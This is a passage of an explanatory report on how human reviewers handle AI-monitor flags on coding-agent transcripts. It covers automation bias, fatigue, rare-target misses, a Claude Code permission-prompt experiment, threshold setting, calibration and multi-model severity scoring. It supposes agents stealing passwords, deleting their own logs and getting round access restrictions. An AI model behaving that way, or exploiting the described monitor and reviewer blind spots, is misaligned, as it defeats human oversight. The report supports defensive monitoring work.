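Many reviewers receive verdicts that clear an action as well as flags. A monitor may flag a case, and an automated investigation like OpenAI's may then conclude that the action was authorised or had no effect. A reviewer who accepts such a conclusion when it is wrong makes the same psychological error as one who accepts a false accusation, but the result is that unsafe behaviour is missed.

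This is probably the most dangerous place for automation bias in the review of flagged cases, because the investigation is usually right, accepting it saves effort, and it may quote evidence. If automated investigations wrongly cleared 20 harmful cases that reviewers would have recognised alone, and reviewers behaved like the physicians who thought a citation supported the wrong answer, they would dismiss about 13 of the 20. At 50C per miss, the total would be 650C, equivalent to 650 needless escalations. The physicians were answering multiple-choice questions about skin disease, so the 13 is only an illustration, but a developer who adds an automated investigation should measure how often it leads reviewers to abandon a correct judgement.

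A low severity score can have the same effect as an explicit all-clear. A reviewer who sees "0.62, minor" may read the transcript looking for reasons to close the case.

### Never opening an unflagged transcript

Reviewers are usually right not to open a transcript the monitor didn't flag. Even if reading it would always settle whether it was harmful, opening it would be justified only if the chance of harm were above the 0.2% calculated earlier, which is about 200 times the average for unflagged transcripts.

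Relying on the lack of a flag becomes an omission error when the reviewer has reason to think the chance is that high. An employee may complain that an agent changed a file it should not have touched. A reviewer may confirm that an agent stole a password in one session, while its other sessions from the same day drew no flag. The team may know that the monitor performs badly on a certain kind of attack. In each case the reviewer has information that the monitor lacked or could not use, and should not ignore it just because the monitor raised no flag. The same applies if the monitor crashed or skipped the transcript, because it never examined the case.

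Omission errors inside a flagged transcript are easier to overlook because the case is recorded as reviewed. If the reviewer checked only step 40 and missed the deleted log at step 212, the team may later treat the whole transcript as safe. A record of which part the reviewer read would be more accurate.

### Signs in the review records

A high rate of agreement with the monitor is weak evidence that reviewers rely on it too much, because they should usually agree with a good monitor. Records of how reviewers came to agree, and of what happened to the cases afterwards, are more informative.

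The clearest sign that a reviewer has accepted a false accusation is a confirmed breach that colleagues later find was authorised or never happened. One case may be an honest mistake, but several from the same reviewer suggest that they are repeating the monitor's account without checking it. Their written reasons can show this sooner. Some will repeat the wording of the monitor's summary and mention nothing that appears only in the transcript. Others may cite a command or message that isn't in the transcript, much as Mosier's pilots remembered cues that had not been present. These reasons are easy to find if reviewers have to cite a numbered step.

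Comparing how reviewers treat a monitor's flags and a colleague's reports can reveal over-reliance on the monitor as well as aversion to it. If reviewers confirm more false accusations when the monitor is named as the source than when a colleague is, they are trusting the monitor too much.

Wrong all-clears leave fewer traces, because nobody investigates a closed case. A team can start by counting how often each reviewer overturns an automated all-clear. If independent checks show that 5% of all-clears are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches half of those, a reviewer who handles 200 should overturn about five. The chance of overturning none is about 0.6%, so a reviewer with no reversals has probably stopped checking. If the software records each reviewer's provisional judgement before showing the investigation's result, the team can also look for reviewers who often change from "suspicious"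 to "harmless" but seldom the reverse. Somebody else can then reread those cases.

Speed is harder to interpret. A reviewer who closes an all-clear in 30 seconds may have recognised a familiar, harmless pattern. Review times that hardly vary between short, simple transcripts and long, complicated ones are more suspicious. Long review times do not rule out automation bias, because people can look at contradictory evidence and discount it.

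When reviewers miss harm in unflagged transcripts, the sign is usually a gap in the records. If every recorded case began with a flag, the team has no evidence about what the monitor misses. The team should keep a separate list of harmful cases that surface in other ways, such as through an employee's complaint or a security alert. For each one, it should check whether the monitor processed the transcript without flagging it, and whether anyone had a reason to open the transcript earlier.

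If reviewers almost never report a problem in a flagged transcript outside the step the monitor marked, either the monitor is finding everything or the reviewers are reading only what it marks and may be missing other problems. A second person can find out which by reading a few of those transcripts from the beginning, without the marks.

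## When harmful cases are rare and sessions are long

Algorithm aversion and automation bias both depend on what a reviewer thinks of the monitor. Two other effects can make reviewers miss harm even when they have no monitor. People detect less the longer they keep watching, which is called the vigilance decrement. They also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

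### Time on watch

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a hand moving round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps after 10 to 15 minutes, and short breaks restored their performance. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, describe the two main explanations for such declines. One is that attention is a resource that runs down with use, so a faster task should tire people sooner. The other is that monotony lets the mind wander, so a slow task should be worse.

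Airports in the European Union follow a limit that probably comes from this research. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, quotes the regulation, under which screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do something else for at least ten. According to Buser and colleagues, the limit did not come from research on X-ray images.

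A four-month test at an international airport compared 22 screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes at a stretch with 19 who kept to about 20. The airport's software added pictures of prohibited items to the images of some bags, so the researchers knew how many the screeners caught. Both groups caught about 86%. In the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners were handling many images a minute, which was also when they sped up. Meuter and Lacherez had found in 2016 that the decline in detection at another airport also depended on pace. Above 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, but at a slower pace it held steady. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, a laboratory study from 2020, screeners' performance did not fall over an hour, with or without breaks, although breaks made the work less distressing.

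Buser and colleagues conclude that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes would be feasible for most screeners. Their screeners could stop when they felt tired, so fixed sessions of the same length might hurt performance more. Differences between individuals explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time, pace and the other measured factors combined.

These declines are smaller than the vigilance decrement's reputation would suggest, probably because of the task's design. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, point out that in a classic vigilance task the signal vanishes within moments, so a lapse of attention becomes a miss that nobody can correct. A bag stays on the screen until the officer moves the belt, and a transcript reviewer whose attention lapses can scroll back. Pressure to clear a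 queue is therefore a more likely cause of decline than time spent reviewing. But reading hours of an agent's work also takes memory and reasoning that examining an X-ray image doesn't, so the airport figures may be too optimistic for transcripts.

### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects on a screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

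*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people want more evidence before reporting a target, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. It did not reliably make them worse at telling targets from harmless items. The average shift in how much evidence they wanted was large, about 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

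Under Bayes' rule, a reviewer should require more evidence for a rarer event. This becomes a mistake when the reviewer forgets how much worse a miss is than a needless escalation, or stops reading before reaching the evidence. In an influential account of the effect, people who expect to find nothing also stop searching sooner.

The best evidence from professionals at work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that about 1% of all cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed earlier.

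The two readings differed in more than rarity. The radiologists knew that the second one was an experiment, and a clinic has interruptions that a laboratory doesn't. Evans and colleagues reply that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because the task was easy. When the effect does appear, it is hard to reduce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed remedies, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they have not looked at, although practice with frequent targets has helped.

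How well people spot a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The 27% comes from people playing a game and is not a forecast for professionals. Still, a reviewer who often sees agents get round access restrictions, and almost never sees one delete its own logs, may be good at spotting the workarounds but poor at spotting the deletions.

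Unlike most of these participants, reviewers of AI agents seldom learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people received feedback after every answer, probably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. Without that feedback, the effect on AI reviewers may be weaker, and could even reverse for some judgements. When people sort items into categories without feedback and one category becomes rarer, they start to include milder examples in it. A reviewer who rarely sees a serious breach might therefore escalate trivial ones, yet still miss the deletion of a log in a long transcript, because finding an action and judging whether it is unsafe are different tasks.

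### Dangerous commands in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that tested people who were approving an AI agent's actions. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user for permission before running many commands. In auto mode, a classifier checks the commands instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

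Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

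The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%). They refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), regardless of session length, and would have allowed only 6 of the commands that the testers refused.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like a vigilance decrement, but the study cannot separate the effects of time, repetition and the rarity of dangerous commands, which all worked in the same direction. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not report how it chose the moment for the swap, or how many testers were in each group.

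Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts, so tiredness cannot explain most of the misses. If every tester had performed as well as those who had seen few prompts, the overall refusal rate would have risen only from 13.6% to 17%, which means shorter sessions alone would not have fixed the problem.

Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. A fair comparison would also count how many safe commands each side refused. The classifier doesn't block everything, since one customer, Gusto, saw blocks in only about 10% of its sessions. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out in *Auto mode is now the default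 in Claude Code* (2026) that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex.

The 97% alone does not prove that. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.9%. Plans are also a poor comparison, because people reject them for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. The contrast does show that users will object when a prompt concerns something they have an opinion about.

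The experiment is much stronger evidence of inattention, because the right answer was known. Combining it with the approval rate gives a rough estimate of how much evidence a click provides. Suppose the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, as ordinary users refuse 3% of all commands. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 13.6% / 3%, or about 4.5, so it is some evidence of danger. An approval has a ratio of 86.4% / 97%, or about 0.9, so it barely changes the probability of danger. After 50 prompts the approval's ratio would be 0.98, and a record that a person approved an action would be almost no evidence that the action was safe.

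*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users approve prompts so often that they stop paying close attention to them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore be weak evidence of whether users trust the agent.

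Some users stop answering prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for an informed decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. Paying more attention would not have helped those users much, because even a careful reader may not be able to tell from the command alone what it will do.

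Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

### How far this applies to reviewers of flags

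Two differences suggest that people reviewing flags would do better than 13.6%. First, the testers saw dozens of permission prompts with no hint that one command deserved more attention than the rest, whereas a flag marks something that already looks wrong. Second, the testers were trying to finish a coding task, which every prompt interrupted, while a reviewer's task is the review itself.

The test environment could have moved the result either way, because people may be more careful when they know they are being evaluated but less careful when no project of their own is at risk. The commands were short and clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than a harmful step in a transcript of several hours. The 13.6% figure is therefore a reason to be wary of routine approval, but a poor estimate of how many correct flags a reviewer would dismiss.

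Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how a tiring reviewer would affect a system that sends risky actions to a person. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the decline began after 25 reviews, sending the reviewer all 125 actions in the test set let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though some of them ran without review.

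So more human review can make a system less safe, if people tire in roughly this way. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measured it, and says that a study of real people reviewing agents' actions still needs to be done. For permission prompts, the curve seems to start far too high. Anthropic's testers caught 17% early in their sessions, which is below the floor Turan set for an exhausted reviewer.

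### When a monitor filters first

A monitor changes the proportion of harmful cases in the reviewer's queue. The table uses the worked example and assumes each case takes ten minutes to read.

| What the reviewer reads | Share that is harmful | Average reading time per harmful case |
|---|---|---|
| Random transcripts | 0.01% | about 1,700 hours |
| Unfiltered flags | 0.89% | about 19 hours |
| Filtered flags | 12.6% | about 80 minutes |

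Harmful cases are about as rare among unfiltered flags as cancers were among the mammograms in Evans and colleagues' clinic. Among filtered flags, their frequency is closer to that of the tools in Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment when one display in ten contained a tool. If the miss rates from these two studies carried over, a reviewer of all 1,009 unfiltered flags would miss 30% of the 9 harmful cases and find 6.3. A reviewer of the 57 filtered flags would miss 16% of 7.2 harmful cases and find 6.0. The filter would therefore reduce the reading by about 95% with almost no loss in harmful cases found.

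Those miss rates come from pictures of tools, so this only illustrates how a filter could offset some of its own errors. Evans and colleagues suggested testing the same idea directly in medicine by inserting known cancers at the follow-up stage, where radiologists see only patients whom screening has flagged and cancer is much more common.

The gain does not extend to the 2.8 harmful cases that never reach the reviewer. Filtering can also make particular kinds of harm rarer in the queue while making harm in general more common there. Suppose the filter removes nearly all flags about deleted logs, and only one in 700 cases that reach the reviewer involves a deleted log. That would be as rare as the items that players of Airport Scanner usually missed. At 57 cases a week, the reviewer would see a deleted log about once every 12 weeks.

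Claude Code's auto mode similarly puts a filter before the person. Its classifier handles most actions and returns the session to manual approval only after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. The user sees far fewer prompts, but gets no chance to stop a dangerous command that the classifier allows.

### Limits on sessions and queues

No experiment has established how long a person can review AI transcripts before missing more harmful cases. Based on the airport studies, 30 to 40 minutes between breaks is a reasonable first guess, though the studies support letting reviewers stop when they feel tired more strongly than they support a strict limit. A complicated transcript may take longer than that to read, and a forced break in the middle could make the reviewer lose track of what the agent was doing, so breaks between cases are safer.

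Pace deserves more attention than session length, since the screeners' detection fell over time only when they worked fast. At ten minutes a case, the 57 filtered flags take 9.5 hours a week, which one person can manage alongside other work. The 1,009 unfiltered flags take 168 hours, or about four people working full time. One person clearing them all in a 40-hour week would have 2.4 minutes for each and would probably skim.

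A team can therefore set its queue size by dividing its reviewers' available hours by the time a proper reading takes. It should record the remaining cases as unread. If reviewers skimmed them instead, their dismissals would look like human judgements but, like the approvals in Claude Code, carry almost no information.

Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 trajectories a week. At ten minutes each, that would be just over eight hours' work for the whole team, so long sessions are easy to avoid. Harmful cases can still be rare in a queue that small. If reviewers miss as many harmful cases at the start of a session as at the end, rarity is a more likely cause than fatigue, and more breaks will not help.

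## Choosing which cases reach the reviewer and how they are scored

Once a team knows how many cases its reviewers can read properly, it has to choose which cases to send them by setting the monitor's threshold and perhaps adding a filter. It also has to decide whether reviewers see a plain flag, a graded level or a number.

### Fitting the queue to the hours

Suppose two reviewers each have eight hours a week and reading a case properly takes ten minutes, so together they can read 96 cases a week. If they reserve 16 of those readings for dropped flags and unflagged transcripts, 80 remain for the main queue.

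The average should be below 80 flags a week, because the number will vary. If flags arrive independently at an average of 65 a week, more than 80 will arrive in about one week in 30. At an average of 80, the queue would overflow in nearly half of all weeks. One misbehaving agent can set off dozens of flags at once, so a real team probably needs more slack than an average of 65 leaves.

### Setting the threshold

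One way to set a threshold is to fix the false-alarm rate. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a monitor scored each transcript from 0 to 1, and the threshold was the score at which the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. That rate is practical in an experiment, but it would produce 5,000 false alarms in the worked example.

The table adds a stricter and a more lenient threshold to the example, with invented detection rates. The last column covers only the extra flags from each move to a more lenient threshold.

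| Threshold | Flags | Harmful cases flagged | Harmful cases missed | Harmful share of the added flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 207 | 7 | 3 | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 1,009 | 9 | 1 | 0.25% |
| 0.4 | 5,009 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.013% |

The choice of how low to set the threshold should depend on the last column. Under the earlier assumptions, reading a case is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 0.2%. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 is therefore barely worthwhile, and lowering it to 0.4 is not. The threshold can also differ by type of misbehaviour. If missing a leaked password is 250 times as bad as a needless escalation, instead of 50 times, the break-even chance of harm for that type drops to 0.04%.

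This calculation assumes that reviewers respond to each flag in the same way however many they receive. That assumption failed in a study by Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in which students in a simulated chemical plant had to repair faulty containers and could not check whether an alarm was right. With a lenient threshold, 43% of alarms were correct, compared with 69% with a strict one. The strict alarm was designed to miss about 7 of 30 faulty containers, and the lenient one only about 1. Yet the students with the strict alarm missed significantly fewer faulty containers, because they acted on every alarm, while most of those with the lenient alarm ignored some.

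Wickens and Colcombe found the opposite in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, where student pilots could check the alarm against a traffic display. The pilots did better when the alarm erred towards false alarms. A lenient threshold therefore seems safer when reviewers have time to read the transcripts. If they are so busy that they judge flags by the monitor's reputation, a stricter threshold may catch more harm.

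Reviewers should have a say in the threshold but probably should not set it alone. Meyer and Sheridan argue in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that letting users adjust a threshold helps only if they have the relevant information and can adjust it correctly. Reviewers see every false alarm but hardly any misses, so they are likely to set the threshold too high.

### Adding a filter

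Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves 207 flags, which would take about 35 hours to read, and 7 of them are harmful. Keeping it at 0.6 and adding the filter from the worked example leaves 57 flags, of which 7.2 are harmful. The filter therefore keeps about as many harmful flags with roughly a quarter of the reading.

It can do this because it spends more effort on each case than a monitor could afford to spend on all of them. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), a study by an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives costs for a range of monitors. Its recommended cheap model cost $0.04 per transcript, and a panel of three leading models cost $0.89. At those prices, the cheap model could read all 100,000 transcripts for $4,000 and the panel could re-examine the 1,009 flags for about $900. Running the panel on everything would cost $89,000. (These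 prices come from coding sessions in mid-2026, and longer transcripts would cost more.)

Saving money this way does not help catch the cases the first monitor misses. A team should therefore judge the two stages together by the share of harmful cases that reach a person, which is 72% in the example. GovAI recommends that companies publish a similar figure, the share of synthetic attack transcripts that their monitoring sends to human review.

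### What a score of 0.7 means

A score is calibrated as a probability if it matches how often cases with that score are harmful, so about 70% of cases scored 0.7 should be harmful. A team can test this by grouping reviewed cases by score and counting the harmful ones in each group. If 24 of 300 cases scored around 0.7 are harmful, reviewers should read that score as an 8% chance that a case is harmful.

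A useful monitor must be calibrated and also give harmful transcripts higher scores than harmless ones. In the example, where 1 in 10,000 transcripts is harmful, a monitor that gave every transcript a score of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help a reviewer choose which transcript to open.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. When a team moves a calibrated monitor from test data to real traffic, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

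odds in real traffic = odds from the score × (base-rate odds in traffic / base-rate odds in the test)

Suppose half the test cases were harmful, so the base-rate odds of harm were 1 to 1. A score of 0.7 then means the odds that a case is harmful are 7 to 3. In traffic with base-rate odds of 1 to 9,999, the same score means a chance of about 1 in 4,300. The correction assumes that harmful test cases look like harmful cases in traffic, and that harmless test cases look like harmless ones. If planted failures are easier to spot than real ones, the team needs reviewed cases from its own traffic.

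On a severity scale, a score of 8 out of 10 means that an action was serious, not that there is an 80% chance it was unsafe. It may be certain that an agent broke a trivial rule, or there may be a small chance that it leaked a customer database. The escalation rule needs both the probability and the loss, so a single score that mixes them is hard to use. The 0.8 in the token example measured how unsafe a step looked, and it could be converted to a probability only by comparing it with reviewed cases.

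### Sixteen models on one severity scale

To test how far monitors agree about severity, Apollo Research had 16 language models score 2,904 coding-agent transcripts from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic), and it reported the results in July 2026. An AI editor had inserted failures into real coding sessions, including exposed passwords, unauthorised deletions and ignored instructions. Each model was told which type of failure to grade but not what the editor had inserted. A separate pipeline of several models, which was given that information, produced a reference score.

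The table shows some of the scores for two transcripts. In the first, an agent asked to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline, changing live data in ways that were hard to reverse. In the second, an agent saved a website token that was public by design.

| Scored by | Ran the production pipeline | Saved a public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
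| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Average of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 6 | 5 |

Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation in the first case but gave it less weight because the fix worked and the system was internal. With a threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would flag both cases and the two Claude models would flag neither. Thresholds therefore have to be set separately for each model.

The average in the last row ranks the two cases correctly, which GPT-5.5 alone does not, but a threshold of 7 on the average would miss the serious case. A team that starts averaging scores therefore needs to reset its threshold.

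Averaging scores from different models helped modestly over the whole set. GPT-5.5, the single model closest to the reference, was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding Opus 4.8 reduced that to 0.85, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to 0.82. These gains are upper bounds, because Apollo chose the best combinations on the same data it used to measure them. Asking one model repeatedly helped much less, because repetition removes random variation but not a consistent tendency to be harsh or mild.

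The best combinations always included models from different companies. Errors were strongly correlated among the Claude models (up to 0.78) and between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (0.76). These results support using a second monitor from another company more strongly than Hossain and colleagues' results did, although their models compared pairs of responses and did not score severity.

Apollo's main caveat is that its reference scores also came from language models. Its staff checked 100 of these scores by hand and agreed with 99, but a monitor still scored well by agreeing with other models, which may share its mistakes. Averaging may also look better than it is, because several models produced the reference. The study is good evidence that models use a severity scale differently from one another, but it can't be used to estimate the probability that a real flag is correct, since Apollo chose which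 failures to insert and how many.

### Showing a flag, a level or a number

A plain flag looks the same whether the monitor's score was 0.61 or 0.99. The usual alternative is a likelihood alarm, which has two or more levels, such as an amber warning for a possible problem and a red alarm for a probable one.

*Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) introduced the idea. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers, and an alarm told them how likely the numbers were to contain a signal. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load. But according to Schuler, the experiment had only six participants, and the alarms outperformed a plain one only when the tracking was difficult.

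*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) reports a larger test. Forty-four students watched 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, and could not check the alarms. Each of the three systems raised 68 alerts, about 29 of them correct. The last two columns are estimates from the published response rates and assume that students could not tell true alerts from false ones within an alert level.

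| Alert levels | Alerts acted on | Needless repairs | Faulty containers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 38 of 68 | 22 | 13 |
| Two | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 52 warnings | 11 | 12 |
| Three | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 18 amber warnings, 1 of 34 yellow warnings | 9 | 9 |

The students made fewer wrong decisions with more levels, almost entirely because they made fewer needless repairs. Misses did not differ reliably between the systems. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that students with three levels treated yellow as "safe" and the other two as "act", much as if they had one alarm with a stricter threshold.

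Zirk and colleagues tested this by including that strict alarm in their experiment. It did better than both graded systems, and 10 of the 14 students using the three-level system ignored most of the yellow warnings. The three-level system still did better than the plain lenient alarm, but the two-level system's advantage over that alarm was too small to be reliable.

Graded alarms seem to help less when people can check. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a "maybe" level to the pilots' alarm. The pilots responded faster with it when the flying task was easy and more slowly when it was hard, the opposite of what Sorkin and colleagues' result would suggest. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no advantage over a plain alarm when checking the raw data took more effort. Reading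 a transcript takes a lot of effort, so graded alarms may not help much if a reviewer has to read every case anyway.

Likelihood labels could do harm. The yellow warnings that students ignored were correct 18% of the time, more often than the filtered flags in the worked example (13%). The students were right to ignore them, because a miss was no worse for them than a needless repair. A reviewer for whom a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless escalation should escalate a case with similar odds, but may not if it is labelled "low likelihood". Labels such as "read today" and "read this week" would avoid suggesting that the lower level is safe.

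At the highest level, the opposite risk is that reviewers trust flags too much. Schuler combined data from 22 studies and estimated that people start following alarms without checking when about 70% are correct, though only three of the studies had data on checking alarms. If 88% of a monitor's top-level flags are correct, reviewers may stop reading them, so the team should look for commission errors, where reviewers accept a wrong flag, at that level.

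There is little reason to expect a precise number to work better than levels. Zirk and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Shurtleff in which alarms with four, six and eight stages did not differ significantly. A number such as 0.73 also suggests an accuracy that few monitors have. The number is still useful for sorting the queue and for later analysis, so the software should record it even if reviewers see only a level. If reviewers see a number, it should be a tested probability, with severity shown separately.

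### Telling reviewers how often flags are correct

Schuler distinguishes two kinds of help. Alarm validity information is raw data a person can use to check an alarm, such as a photograph or, for a reviewer, the transcript. Likelihood information is how often the alarms are correct.

The type of likelihood information matters. Schuler reanalysed an experiment by Du and colleagues in which 60 students did a tracking task while an aid reported threats in drone images, which the students could open to check. One group knew how often the aid was right when it raised an alarm and how often it was right when it didn't. A second group knew its overall accuracy, and a third knew what share of threats it detected and what share of safe scenes it cleared.

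With the less reliable aid, 54% of alarms and 92% of silences were correct. In the second half of the experiment, the first group accepted 85% of silences without checking but still checked 74% of alarms. The other two groups accepted 49% and 36% of silences without checking. The first group also had the highest total scores. For AI monitors, overall accuracy would be especially misleading because it doesn't show how few flags are correct.

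Schuler's own experiment found a smaller benefit. In it, 52 students knew that alarms were correct 67% of the time and silences 75%. They were compared with 26 students from an earlier experiment who did not know these rates. By the third quarter of the trials, the informed students were following about 57% of alarms without checking, and the others 48%. By the end, all the groups were at 55–57%, and their total scores did not differ reliably. Everyone received feedback after each trial, so the uninformed students could learn the rates from it. People who review AI behaviour seldom get such feedback, so they may benefit more from being told the rates, but the experiment did not test that.

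Half of the informed students saw the rates as counts, which made more of them trust silences but did not raise their scores. Counts may still make the rates easier to understand. In a 1998 study that Schuler cites, 48 physicians worked out the chance that a positive test was correct. They got the right answer in 46% of cases when given counts, but in only 10% when given probabilities. A reviewer could see a line such as "26 of the last 200 flags at this level were harmful". The team should base that figure on independently checked cases.

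### Replacing the monitor or the agent

Over time, reviewers learn what a monitor's scores and flags usually mean, for example that a 5 deserves attention or that flags about deleted files are mostly wrong. A new model, or even a new prompt, can suddenly make that knowledge out of date.

In the production-pipeline case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the transcript 2 and its successor, Sonnet 5, scored it 5. With a threshold of 4, the transcript would have been flagged only after the upgrade. This is only one transcript, but developers do switch monitors to newer models. Between April and August 2026, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 as its fuller monitor. Apollo Research advised against using Opus 4.6 as a single judge and ranked Opus 4.8 best, so the change was probably an improvement, but reviewers can still be misled if they interpret the new monitor's scores as they did the old one's.

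Replacing the agent changes what a flag means even if the monitor stays the same. If the new agent misbehaves a tenth as often as the one in the worked example, a filtered flag no longer justifies escalation by itself. The new agent may also misbehave in ways the monitor detects less well, which would make the absence of a flag less reassuring.

People adjust unevenly to changes in an aid's accuracy. Schuler describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which an aid's accuracy switched between 55% and 95%. People's use of the aid rose slowly when it improved and fell more sharply when it got worse. Reviewers may therefore be slow to trust a monitor that has improved, and without feedback they may not notice the change at all.

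Before replacing a monitor, a team can keep a set of past transcripts whose correct labels it has established independently, and run the old and new monitors on all of them. It should then run both on live traffic for a week or two. If the old monitor flagged 1% of transcripts at a threshold of 0.6 and the new one flags 1% at 0.45, 0.45 is a reasonable starting threshold. The two monitors may still flag different transcripts, so somebody should read the cases on which they disagree, especially those that only the old one flagged.

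The team should next re-estimate what share of cases at each score is harmful. If reviewers see levels instead of raw scores, the team can move the boundaries so that each level keeps roughly its old meaning. Collecting enough cases takes time. If two weeks with 57 filtered flags each turned up 15 harmful cases, the true share would be between about 8% and 21%. That range is enough to show that the share is above a 2% cutoff, but not whether it is above a 10% one. The team should also make a new estimate for each new agent, without pooling in the old agent's results.

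Reviewers should hear about the upgrade before the first new flag arrives. A useful notice would give the date, the expected number of flags, the best estimate of how many will be correct, and a few familiar cases with their old and new scores. It should also say which estimates are still uncertain. If the software records the monitor and agent versions with every decision, the team can later tell whether a jump in dismissals came from the reviewers or from the upgrade.

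## Choosing what the reviewer sees, and in what order

The team has to choose what the reviewer sees on the screen for each case. The monitor's verdict can appear alone, with a confidence figure, or with a written explanation. The screen can also quote passages from the transcript without the verdict, or show the verdict only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement. None of the experiments in this section used flags about AI agents, but in two of them people checked what a language model had written.

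### Verdicts with a written explanation

In theory, a reviewer who sees the monitor's reasons can reject a verdict when the reasons are bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* on three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so nobody could do well just by following it. Each group had about 100 people. For each task, one group saw the AI's answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in the reviews or gave a short argument for the LSAT answer.

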